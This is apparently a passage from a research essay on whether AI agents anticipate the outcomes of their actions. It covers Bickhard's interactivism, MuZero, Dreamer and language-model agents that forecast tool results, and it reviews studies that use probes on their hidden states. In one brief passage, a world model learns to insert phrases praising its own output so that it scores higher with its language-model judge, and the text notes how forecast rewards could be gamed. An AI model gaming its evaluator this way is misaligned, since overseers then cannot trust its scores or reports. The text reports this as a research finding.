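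This is close to Bickhard's distinction between contact and content, but Sutton and Bickhard draw different conclusions. In Sutton's view, a database that contains "birds have wings" has knowledge, but people will have to maintain it. Bickhard would say that the sentence represents nothing for the database.

Sutton also counted search as a kind of verification. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could confirm that a move was good by searching the positions it led to. But he pointed out that such programs take the results of each move as given. This is harmless in chess, where a programmer can enter the rules correctly. When a program has learned the rules, search checks a move against the program's own model, not the world.

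### Schemas, corridors and failed steps

Some researchers had already built programs that tested predictions by acting. In *Made-Up Minds* (1991), the computer scientist Gary Drescher described a program, based on Piaget's account of infancy, that controlled a simulated hand and eye in a small grid world. Its units, called schemas, each specified a context, an action and the result expected to follow, and the program tracked how reliably that result followed when the action was taken in that context.

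Sometimes a schema worked for a while and then stopped, although nothing the program could sense had changed. For example, reaching left ends in a touch as long as an object is there, even if the eye is looking elsewhere. In such cases, the program could create a new item for whatever condition made the schema work. The item is implicitly defined in Bickhard's sense, because the program identifies the condition only by the interaction it supports.

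Stojanov and Kulakov drew directly on Bickhard in *Interactivist approach to representation in epigenetic agents*. Their simulated agent, Petitagé, has an "inborn" sequence of moves and skips any move that a wall blocks. They turned off its navigation system and ran it in two mazes. In a maze of corridors, the sequences it carried out averaged 19.6 moves, mostly forward. In a more open maze, they averaged 26.9 moves and had more turns. Using statistical tests, the researchers could largely identify which maze a sequence came from.

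That result demonstrates only contact. The same interaction turns out differently in different surroundings, but the researchers sorted the sequences, and nothing in the experiment required Petitagé to expect one kind of sequence over another. Stojanov and Kulakov acknowledged that the agent still needed a pattern detector to tell the mazes apart and act accordingly.

A later design comes closer to what Bickhard describes. Hadfi (2018), in *Investigating Enactive Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, tested an agent that picks an intended interaction, such as "step", then records the interaction that took place, which may be "step fails". If the two differ, the attempt has failed. The agent learns which interactions tend to follow which, and favors likely and valuable ones. A successful step is worth 10, a failed step −1 and a turn −0.3.

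The agent gradually learned to avoid walls. It also collected food, though none of its values concerned food. It scored between 50 and 60, compared with about 20 for a standard reinforcement-learning program, when both were limited to looking a short way ahead. Its score fell as Hadfi let it use longer sequences, because these took a long time to try out and left it stuck in poor parts of the maze. The agent can detect a violated expectation in the middle of a task, but its design doesn't scale well even to four basic interactions.

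### MuZero

A program can use a world model to plan when it has to make a decision, or to generate simulated experience from which it learns how to behave (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). DeepMind's MuZero uses its world model to plan.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

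s⁰ = h(o₁, ..., oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

The function h turns the observations so far into an internal state. The function g takes that state and a possible action a, and returns a predicted reward r and a new internal state. The function f takes any internal state and estimates which actions look promising, p, and how well things will go from there, v. MuZero applies g repeatedly to follow imagined sequences of actions. It runs 800 of these simulations for each move in a board game and 50 in an Atari video game, and usually chooses the action the search explored most.

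MuZero learned a substitute for the rules of Go, chess and shogi, and matched AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that had been given the rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times that of human testers.

MuZero's internal state only has to support predictions of rewards, values and promising actions. It doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen. Bickhard should approve of this, since he rejects inner copies of the world. But it also means that MuZero can be wrong about very little. If a background wall changes color without affecting any reward, value or choice, none of MuZero's predictions is false.

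Its errors come to light in training. MuZero stores the games it plays. The training procedure later takes a stretch of a stored game, runs the model five steps ahead using the actions that MuZero really took, and compares the predictions with what followed:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error)

(A further term keeps the network's weights small.) The procedure then adjusts all three functions to reduce the loss. During play, MuZero starts each search from the latest observations, so it responds to a surprising move by its opponent. But it does not detect that an earlier prediction has failed, because no step in the algorithm compares the new position with what the previous search predicted.

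### Dreamer

Dreamer uses its world model to generate practice. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version, which has a world model, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. At each time step, the world model does the following:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

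zₜ ~ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)

The memory h summarizes what has happened so far, including the last action. The model predicts the next internal state, ẑ, from h alone. When the actual input x arrives, an encoder combines it with h to produce the actual internal state, z. Other parts of the model use h and z to predict the reward and whether the episode will continue, and to reconstruct the input. The symbol ~ means that the value is drawn at random from the distribution.

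Dreamer therefore predicts the internal state in which its action will leave it, which is what interactivists mean by an outcome. In training, it compares the predicted distribution p with the actual one, q:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q · ln(q / p)

As a simplified example, suppose there are two internal states, one typical of a door that opens and one typical of a door that sticks. After a push, the model predicts (0.9, 0.1). If the door opens and the encoder gives (0.95, 0.05), the mismatch is about 0.02. If the door sticks and the encoder gives (0.05, 0.95), the mismatch is about 2.0. Dreamer ignores mismatches below 1, so only the stuck door would change the model.

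A model that predicts its own internal states can succeed trivially. If the encoder produced the same z whatever happened, every prediction would be correct but would carry no information about the world. This resembles avoiding prediction error by sitting in a dark room, and it could also be a problem for a theory like Bickhard's that makes outcomes internal. One part of Dreamer's training is designed to make z easier to predict, though it has a tenth of the weight of the part that improves the predictions. Reconstructing the input and ignoring small mismatches between z and its prediction both keep z informative. Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's performance depends mainly on the reconstruction.

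Training a model to reconstruct images can make it neglect small objects, because an object's share of the error depends on how much of the image it affects, not on what an agent can do with it. *FOCUS*, a 2025 paper on robots that handle objects, reports that Dreamer's reconstructions often blur small objects that barely stand out from the background. In one case, a banana came out as a cloudy patch. A robot that has to pick up the banana would benefit from a model that represented the banana more clearly, even if it lost some detail about the table.

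To train its actor, Dreamer starts from a stored situation and simulates 16 steps, with the actor choosing the actions and the world model predicting the results. The critic estimates the reward that will follow those steps. Training then makes the actor more likely to take actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. When Dreamer acts in its environment, it takes the action the actor chooses, without looking ahead. Its predictions therefore guide its choices only indirectly, through the actor's training.

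Dreamer did well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings. In the video game Minecraft, it was the first program to collect diamonds without human examples or a specially designed sequence of lessons, and it found them in every training run. (Hafner and colleagues made the game easier by speeding up the breaking of blocks and allowing single commands for crafting tools.)

### Learning from other people's play

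Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to play Minecraft without acting in the real game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then improved its behavior entirely inside the world model. They tested it in the real game for 1,000 episodes. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them, made an iron one in 29 percent, and got diamonds in 0.7 percent. Getting diamonds takes human players about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

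They also had a person play inside the world model as if it were the game. The person could complete 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 of 16 in the best earlier model they tested. After the player had placed a few blocks, the earlier model tended to generate large structures the player had not built.

In another experiment, the model received all the video but recorded actions for only 100 hours of it. On two measures of how well it predicted the effects of actions, it got 85 and 100 percent of the benefit of having actions for all the video. So the model seems to have learned mostly by watching, and to have needed only about 4 percent of the action data to learn what the keys and mouse do. Bickhard's view allows for passive input to be useful, since he accepts that sorting inputs helps to set up indications. The 100 hours of actions can be seen as turning what the model had learned by watching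 into anticipations of what a player could do.

These anticipations seem to be about Dreamer 4's *own* interactions, even though it learned them from other people's key presses. An anticipation concerns what would happen if this agent pressed this key now, no matter how the agent learned to anticipate that, just as someone can learn that a stove is hot by watching others.

A more important problem is that Dreamer 4 cannot correct its world model's errors. When the first Dreamer acted on a false prediction during training, the result could enter its stored experience and improve the model. Dreamer 4 practices in a fixed world model, so if the model wrongly predicts that a strategy will work, more practice will only make the agent better at that strategy. As a precaution, Hafner and colleagues trained the world model's predictions on ordinary play rather than on clips selected for success,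 which would have made the model too optimistic.

### Whether competent agents must have a model

MuZero and Dreamer contain world models because engineers built them in. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world model, even if nobody designed it to.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or choices between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Anyone who can see what the agent does when given different goals can then estimate the probability P that a given action leads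 from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when n is 50 and about 0.03 when n is 500. Agents that can manage longer sequences must therefore have more accurate models.

The proof uses bets. Suppose a push opens a door with probability 0.7. We tell the agent that it can succeed either by pressing a red button and then having the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or by pressing a blue button and then having it open more than k times. The best choice is blue when k is 6, since the chance of more than 6 openings is 0.65, and red when k is 7, since the chance of at most 7 openings is 0.62. We can infer from where the agent switches that the door opens about 70 percent of the time.

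Real agents are rarely competent at every goal. Richens and colleagues tested an agent in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment from its choices. The model's average error shrank as the agent learned to handle longer sequences.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, and showed that competence at far fewer goals is enough. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, pointed out a limit to the theorem. If an imperfect agent decides using only its current state and goal, then for any δ below 1 there is some long goal at which it does worse than the theorem allows. Similarly, when small failures multiply,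 an agent that does 99 percent as well as possible on each of 500 steps does less than 1 percent as well as possible on the whole sequence. Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time, such as what happens when the agent pushes a particular door. Their test requires the examiner to already know that transition's true probability, so people can use it to check the agent, but the agent can't use it to check itself.

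As an exception, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent can be perfect at goals it must achieve with its next action even though its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities of their outcomes. A frog that only ever flicked its tongue at the nearest fly might be such an agent. But the frog could still be prepared for a successful flick and react to a miss, so an interactivist can say it anticipates something even if nobody could recover a world model from its behavior.

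A model that can be recovered from an agent's behavior need not involve anticipation. Someone could work out a lot about the tides from a ferry timetable that avoids low water, even though a timetable can't anticipate anything. Richens and colleagues say their theorem shows that the agent's behavior encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

### A door that no longer opens

The table below applies the anticipation condition to each design. It also covers whether the predictions guide the program's choices, as Bickhard's indications do.

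| Design | Are the predictions about its own interactions? | Do they guide its choices? | Can it find them violated while acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive state representations | yes | not without a controller | it registers surprise, but not that its model is wrong |
| Drescher's schemas | yes | yes | yes |
| Hadfi's agent | yes | yes | yes |
| MuZero | yes, but mainly how well they would go | yes, by search | no explicit comparison |
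| Dreamer | yes | through training | the comparison is part of training |
| Dreamer 4 | yes | through training | no explicit comparison |
| Any agent that satisfies the theorem | encoded in its behavior | not shown | not shown |

The simplest programs are best at detecting when their predictions fail, which suggests that doing so has little to do with general ability. Suppose somebody glues a door shut after training. Hadfi's agent tries to step through, records "step fails", and chooses its next interaction accordingly. MuZero and Dreamer also receive an image of the unmoved door, but neither has a built-in signal that the door should have moved.

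Dreamer does better while it is still training, because it keeps acting as it learns and the training procedure prioritizes its most recent experience. A failed push can therefore change the model and eventually the actor. If the training procedure counts as part of the system, the system detects its own error, though with a delay. The finished program alone can't discover that its predictions are wrong, and their content is fixed by past training. Bickhard makes the same objection to Millikan's account of the frog, in which the frog's ancestors fix what its representations mean.

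It seems reasonable to count the training procedure as part of Dreamer while it runs, since it belongs to the same process that acts and predicts. Dreamer then meets the anticipation condition during training and may stop meeting it afterward. (It never meets the self-maintenance condition, because its predictions do nothing to keep it in existence.)

The trained program might still detect violations of its predictions in a way its designers didn't plan. Dreamer's encoder receives both the memory from which the model makes its predictions and the input that actually arrives, so it has the information needed to compare them. If some doors stuck during training, the actor could have learned to try another route after a failed push. One could test this by showing Dreamer the same closed door after a push that should have opened it and after a push that should not have, and checking whether its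 internal state and next action differ. Because Dreamer's memory also records its actions, a difference would be evidence of detection only if it depended on what the model had predicted.

Engineers could also build the comparison in. Dreamer already has both distributions, so calculating the mismatch during play and passing it to the actor would take little extra work. The actor would still have to learn how to respond to it.

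## Language-model agents that predict tool results

Unlike Dreamer, an ordinary language-model agent has no component that predicts what will follow from an action. But its network learned by predicting text, and tool calls usually return text, so the agent may predict their results anyway.

### Three tokens of a test report

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it writes a tool call, outside software runs the call and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model can draw on. The model then reads the result and continues writing.

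While it reads, the network calculates probabilities for the next token, just as it does when it writes. Suppose an agent has changed a line in a faulty program and run the tests again, and the report is "2 tests failed". Treating each word as one token, the figures might be:

| Token | Probability the model gave it | Surprise, −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| tests | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| failed | 0.05 | 3.00 |

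The total surprise is 3.8. If the last word had been "passed" and the model had given it a probability of 0.90, the total would have been 0.9.

The ordinary loop discards these figures. It needs probabilities only to choose tokens for the model to write, and the tool has already supplied these three. The only prediction it uses is the one that follows the last token of the report, because that determines how the model's reply begins. (The network's internal activity while reading does remain available to later steps, so the network might still register the mismatch. Only studies of that activity can show whether it does.)

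Saving the figures wouldn't produce a good error signal by itself. Suppose the report also includes a random 40-character code, with 16 possible values for each character. Even a perfect predictor would have a surprise of 40 × ln 16 ≈ 111 at the code, far more than at "failed", although nothing has gone wrong. In Bickhard's theory, the indicated outcomes form a set, O, which could include every report of passing tests, whatever random code it contains. Token probabilities don't show which reports belong to such a set.

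### Why training often leaves tool output out

Many agents learn to use tools through reinforcement learning. In one common method, the model attempts a task several times, and the training procedure compares each attempt's score, Sᵢ, with the group's mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (Sᵢ − μ) / σ

loss = −Σᵢ Aᵢ Σₜ mₜ · ln p(tokenₜ)

Training makes tokens from attempts with a positive A more likely and tokens from attempts with a negative A less likely. The mask, m, is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tool output.

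Suppose one attempt in four succeeds. Its A is 1.73, and each of the others has an A of −0.58. Without the mask, training would make every token of the unsuccessful attempts less likely, including the word "failed" in an accurate test report, so the model would learn to predict favorable results. Engineers avoid this by using the mask to apply A only to the tokens the model wrote.

The mask removes a misleading signal, but with it, this part of training doesn't directly reward the model for predicting results well. A separate term solves this by rewarding accurate prediction of tool output whether or not the attempt succeeds. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team at Alibaba, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) added such a term and roughly doubled an agent's performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

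The Qwen team also masked some tool output when training a model to predict results, but did so because some tools mostly repeat the request, so a model can predict their output by copying. When at least 70 percent of the request's words reappeared in the result and less than 30 percent of the result's words were new, only 5 percent of the result's tokens counted in training. File contents and search results counted in full.

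### A simulator in place of the tools

Their model is a language world model, a language model that writes what an environment would return after an action. It learned from more than ten million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, search engines and Android phones.

To test it, the team compared 2,170 predictions with real results. Another language model scored each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and overall quality. File contents created during the task had to match exactly, but timestamps only had to be plausible, which deals with the problem of the random code. The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same model before this training and 58.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Search results were the hardest to predict, and no model scored above 38 on them.

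Because a language model judged its output during training, the world model learned to add phrases praising that output, which raised its scores without making its predictions more accurate. The team countered this partly by having programs check some of the answers.

Even an accurate prediction of a result can miss what an action did. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no output. The effect appears only later, when the agent tries to open the file and gets an error. The paper's simulator therefore records the environment's state as well as the conversation.

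The Qwen team used their world model as a practice environment for other agents. After ordinary practice, an agent's success rate on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark covering 32 software applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5 percent. When the team gave the simulator more background and instructed it to introduce errors and withhold information, practice raised the rate to 36.1 percent. For search tasks, they used the simulator to create fictional worlds, so that agents had to search instead of relying on knowledge from training. After this practice, an agent scored 50.3 on a real search benchmark, compared with 45.6 for one that had practiced with a live search engine.

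In this arrangement, the simulator plays the part of the environment, as a flight simulator does for a pilot. The agent receives the simulator's predictions as the results of its tool calls. These predictions are not the agent's own anticipations, since it may have expected something else. They also don't help it choose an action, because it sees each one only after acting.

### Forecasts from a separate model

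A world model can also predict outcomes before the agent acts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Imagine-then-Plan*, trained one on recorded interactions and let the agent decide how many steps to look ahead. The agent proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and the agent reads this imagined sequence before choosing what to do.

They tested it on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world. An agent using the small model Qwen3-8B completed 41 percent of the tasks with these forecasts, compared with 19 percent using ReAct, a standard method that alternates reasoning with action. After further training in when to look ahead and how to use the forecasts, it completed 89 percent, compared with 71 percent for an agent trained only to imitate expert examples. On a tool-use benchmark, the trained version passed 68 percent of the solvable tasks, and the best baseline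 passed 44 percent.

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy by breaking the predicted and actual states into separate facts and comparing them. Accuracy fell as the agent looked further ahead, because errors build up from step to step. Success peaked when the agent looked three steps ahead.

These forecasts help select the action, because the agent can drop a plan after reading its predicted outcome. But a separate world model produces them. If we count the agent and the world model as one system, it anticipates the results of its own actions. The agent alone receives the forecasts as advice, which it can ignore.

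*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes WorldEvolver, a system that learns from its failed predictions. The agent drafts an action, a world model predicts the result, and the agent makes its final choice. Afterward, the system compares the prediction with the actual result, fact by fact, and turns any mismatch into a written rule for future predictions. It also stores what happened so it can look up similar cases, all without changing the weights of the agent's model or the world model.

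WorldEvolver shows the agent a forecast only if the world model assigned the forecast's tokens a high enough average probability. The surprise in the earlier example depended instead on the probability of the actual result.

The predictions became much more accurate. With the model Gemma-4-26B, the share that exactly matched the real result in ALFWorld rose from 3.6 to 52.9 percent. But task success rose only from 23.9 to 26.1 percent with ReAct. The results for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini were mixed, both with ReAct and with ReflAct, which has the agent reflect on its state and its goal. (ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.)

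| Forecasts given to GPT-5.4-mini | ALFWorld, ReAct | ALFWorld, ReflAct | ScienceWorld, ReAct | ScienceWorld, ReflAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 50.0% | 65.6% | 60.0% |
| Imagine-then-Plan | 38.8% | 30.6% | 60.0% | 58.9% |
| WorldEvolver without the confidence filter | 43.3% | 44.8% | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| WorldEvolver with the filter | 50.8% | 47.0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Imagine-then-Plan did worse than no forecasts in every column. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier results, because here GPT-5.4-mini made the forecasts, whereas Liu and colleagues had trained their world model on the environments. WorldEvolver with the filter did better than no forecasts in two columns and worse in the other two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. A stronger model may already be able to predict most of what the forecasts contain.

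In a preliminary test, perfect forecasts improved an agent's choice of actions and inaccurate ones made it worse. So the agent used the forecasts but couldn't reliably tell which were accurate. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Qian and colleagues for the finding that agents can ignore or misuse simulations.

More accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Clearing WorldEvolver's memory between runs cut the share of forecasts that exactly matched the real result in ScienceWorld from 51.6 to 20.7 percent, but clearing it between tasks lowered task success by only about one percentage point. The agent had five tries at each task and kept its memory from one try to the next, which probably helped. A wrong forecast does no harm if the agent would have acted the same way without it, or if it can recover once it sees the real result.

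A simulator may also predict results better if it can look things up first. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, let a simulator read files and records in the real environment without changing them. For example, a customer's record may identify an account, the account determines which policy applies, and the policy contains an exception that determines the result. If each of three lookups leads to one of ten possible items, a simulator that reads them in order needs at most four reads, while one that must choose all its reads in advance has to consider 1,000 possible paths.

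Their system simulates several courses of action and selects one to carry out. On airline customer-service tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the simulator, success rose from 60 percent with one candidate to 82 percent with sixteen. A simulator that made each prediction from a fixed prompt reached only 50 percent with sixteen candidates. Here the forecasts clearly affect which action the system selects. The rejected options are never carried out, like the tongue flicks that Bickhard's frog indicates but doesn't make.

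### Predictions the agent writes down

An agent can also make its own forecasts. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, tested this on designing molecules. The agent proposes a molecule, writes down the values it expects for five properties and an overall score, and then calls a tool that calculates the actual values. The reward for each proposal is

r = (1 − α) · s + α · (1 − D)

where s is the molecule's score, D is the error in the predictions, and α sets how much prediction matters. Suppose α is 0.2. A molecule with a score of 0.80 and a prediction error of 0.50 earns 0.74, while one with a score of 0.75 and an error of 0.10 earns 0.78. The agent can therefore earn more from a slightly worse molecule that it predicted better. If α were too high, it could do well by proposing dull molecules with predictable properties.

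For an agent that could use tools over several turns, writing predictions raised the average score of the best molecule from 4.07 to 4.33 without any extra training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 4.39, and the agent's prediction errors shrank as it went on. But when models proposed molecules in a single step, predictions made little difference. The score rose from 4.09 to 4.15 for Qwen3-8B, well within the variation between runs, and fell from 3.97 to 3.94 for the older Qwen2.5-7B.

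The same model chooses the molecule and predicts what its tool call will return, so the anticipation belongs to the agent, at least as far as its writing shows. The prediction is also in the context next to the actual result, where the model can compare them. But the agent's instructions require it to write the molecule, then the prediction, and then call the tool immediately, so the written prediction can't change the choice of molecule. It can influence only later proposals and, through training, the model's behavior.

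Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, put the forecast before the action. At each step, their agent writes what it expects to happen, some keywords from that forecast, and its probability q of eventually succeeding. It then reasons further and acts. Training rewards keywords that come up later in the attempt, and scores the probability by

R = I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.8 earns 0.96 if the agent succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. For any given chance of success, an honest estimate earns the most on average.

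When a small model learned to write such forecasts, its average score on seven sets of search questions fell from 38.2 to 37.4. It had learned the format of a forecast but often made up the content, a problem the researchers call the format-capability gap. Forecasting helped only after the model had trained on a large collection of recorded interactions with forecasts inserted. It then raised the average from 39.9 to 41.8. Adding reinforcement learning brought the score to 50.6, compared with 46.1 for a model trained without forecasts.

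The agent makes these forecasts before it acts, so they can help select the action. But the keyword reward is a weaker test of prediction, because an agent may make a keyword appear by searching for it. For example, an agent that forecasts "Rubicon" and then searches for the Rubicon has carried out a plan, whether or not it knew what the search would return.

### Training an agent to predict without requiring it to say so

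The Qwen team also trained an agent's own model to predict results, then gave it ordinary tasks without asking for predictions. The training consisted of single predictions with no tool calls, yet success rose from 33.3 to 39.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5 to 67.9 percent on a benchmark of software repairs. The team compared the model only with itself before this training, so some of the gain may come from extra practice at careful reasoning in general.

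The agent sometimes wrote predictions in its reasoning anyway. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that 78.3 percent of these were correct after the training, up from 69.9 percent. These figures cover only the turns in which the agent wrote a prediction, so they don't show what it expected on other turns.

In one task, a mail server kept rejecting messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent predicted that changing the routing settings would be enough, and it kept adjusting them until time ran out. After the training, it predicted that the server would reject the address before checking the routing, and it added the address to the list of valid recipients. The messages then got through. The prediction seems to have been the agent's own and to have selected the action. The agent had already tried the routing settings without success, and the prediction led it to the list of recipients.

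Learning to predict results can also make an agent worse. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict results before training it to imitate expert play. Its success rate in ALFWorld was 3.1 percent, compared with 12.0 percent without the prediction training. A tool's result often contains a lot that is irrelevant to the next decision, and the relevant facts may have appeared many steps earlier or not at all.

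Their alternative is to ask the agent, in each situation, for three beliefs about how the environment works and three questions. A search through recorded interactions finds relevant evidence, and a larger model uses it to correct the beliefs and answer the questions. The agent then trains on the resulting text. After this training, its success rate on the same test was 24.7 percent. After reinforcement learning, the rate reached 83.1 percent, compared with 76.8 percent for an agent trained on results and 74.0 percent for one given neither kind of training.

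Cai and colleagues checked the accuracy of the training texts, but not of the agent's own predictions. Three language models judged that the evidence supported 80 percent of the texts in one sample. People who checked a smaller sample found that it supported 70 percent.

The agent learns these texts from the situation alone, without first choosing an action. It might learn from one, for example, that a closed drawer has to be opened before anything can go into it. This would help the agent choose, but it need not be an expectation about its next tool call. The loop also stays the same, so if the agent later runs tests and reads "2 tests failed", the software still discards the probability its model gave to "failed".

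## Evidence from inside language-model agents

The software around an agent discards its model's token probabilities, but researchers can still examine the network's internal activity. At each token, every layer of the network produces a hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that later steps can use. If an agent anticipates what a tool will return, researchers should be able to find signs of that anticipation in the hidden states.

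Their usual instrument is a linear probe. They collect many hidden states h, label each one with a fact, such as whether the agent's program currently passes its tests, and find the weights w and constant b that best predict the label:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. The network itself doesn't change.

Researchers often score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose a probe gives scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 to three programs that pass their tests, and 0.6 and 0.2 to two that fail. It scores the passing program higher in five of the six pairs, so its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

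A probe's high AUC shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, a botanist can read past droughts from a tree's rings, although the tree does not use that information. For an interactivist, a successful probe therefore establishes only contact, because it shows only that internal states vary with something else.

### Programs the agent has not written yet

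In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) probed Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B while the two models worked as coding agents. The 1,231 tasks came from two benchmarks of real software problems, SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Each model made up to ten attempts per task, for a total of 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps. After every edit, the researchers checked four properties of the program. The table gives the AUC of the best probe for each property.

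| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| It fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| It fails a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The scores for parsing on Verified are low because more than 92 percent of those programs parse, which left the probe few failures to learn from. Probes for whether a program passes the tests also worked on the benchmark they hadn't been trained on, with AUCs between about 0.65 and 0.78.

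Silva and colleagues then trained probes to predict the same properties k steps ahead. For Laguna, the AUC for predicting whether the tests pass was about 0.77 on Verified and 0.82 on Pro at k = 0. It fell to about 0.55 and 0.65 at 25 steps, and to 0.52 and 0.60 at 50. They use the term "latent programming horizon" for how many steps ahead the probes can predict, and estimate it at roughly 25.

All runs of a task went into the same part of the data, so no probe was tested on a task it had trained on. Retraining the probes with randomly shuffled labels lowered the AUC to 0.50, which is chance level. The AUC would have been higher if the probes could fit arbitrary labels to new cases.

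Neither precaution addresses another weakness in the look-ahead result. A program keeps its label until the next edit, and the median run had only two edits, so the program 25 steps from now may often be the one the agent already has. Predicting its test results would then take no foresight. A cleaner test would count only cases in which the agent edits the program in between.

### Whether the probes detect easy tasks

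Task difficulty could also explain much of the look-ahead. If a hidden state contains signs that a task is easy, a probe can predict that the program will eventually pass, even if nothing in the network anticipates a particular edit.

Splitting the data by task stops a probe from memorizing which tasks the agent solved, but the probe can still learn what easy tasks have in common, such as a clear bug report. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between difficulty and success, so a probe that relied entirely on difficulty would fall to 0.50 too.

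*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second a score of 0.9. Its AUC is 0.90 across all 20 runs, but only 0.50 within either task, because every run of a task gets the same score.

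They then reanalyzed Silva and colleagues' runs on SWE-Bench Verified. They cut each run after one, three, five or ten turns and trained probes to predict whether it would eventually succeed. When they compared only runs of the same task, the average AUC was 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. The Laguna data ruled out an AUC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53. They could also identify the agent's software project almost perfectly from the hidden states, which would help a probe estimate difficulty.

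Difficulty therefore probably explains much of the long-range look-ahead, but the evidence is incomplete. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted the final result of a run, not the result of its next edit, and they looked only at the first ten turns. Signals specific to a run may appear later. Measures of the agent's visible behavior were also near chance early on, but they reached 0.656 within tasks once they covered complete runs.

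A milder version of the same doubt applies to the probes for the current program. A program that needs repair fails its tests at the start, so a probe could be fairly accurate using the task's difficulty and how long the agent has worked on it. To rule this out, researchers could compare runs of the same task at the same step, some just before an edit that passes and others just before one that fails.

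### Three things an agent might anticipate

A probe that passed this test might still not have found an anticipated outcome. The information it decodes could be about the agent's own next output, whether the whole task will succeed, or what the environment will return. For an agent that calls tools, an outcome in Bickhard's sense is the state the agent enters when it reads a tool's result, so only an expectation about what the environment will return is directly an anticipated outcome.

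Several studies decode the agent's own next output. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, averaged a model's hidden states over two or three example requests for each tool, then predicted which tool a new request needed by finding the closest average. Some of this accuracy may reflect only the topic of the request, since a separate program that saw just the request did about as well. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool at all, with an AUC above 0.9 before the model had written any of its reasoning.

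Longer sequences of moves are harder to decode. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a probe in a grid world got the next move right 66 percent of the time, but all of the next five moves only 7 percent of the time. Guessing among four directions would give 25 percent and 0.1 percent. A plan's effect on the hidden states also fades quickly. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports that exchanging one plan for another changed the hidden states about a quarter as much at the second action as at the first.

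None of this is an anticipated outcome. A frog about to flick its tongue left may have internal activity specific to that movement without being prepared for anything that follows.

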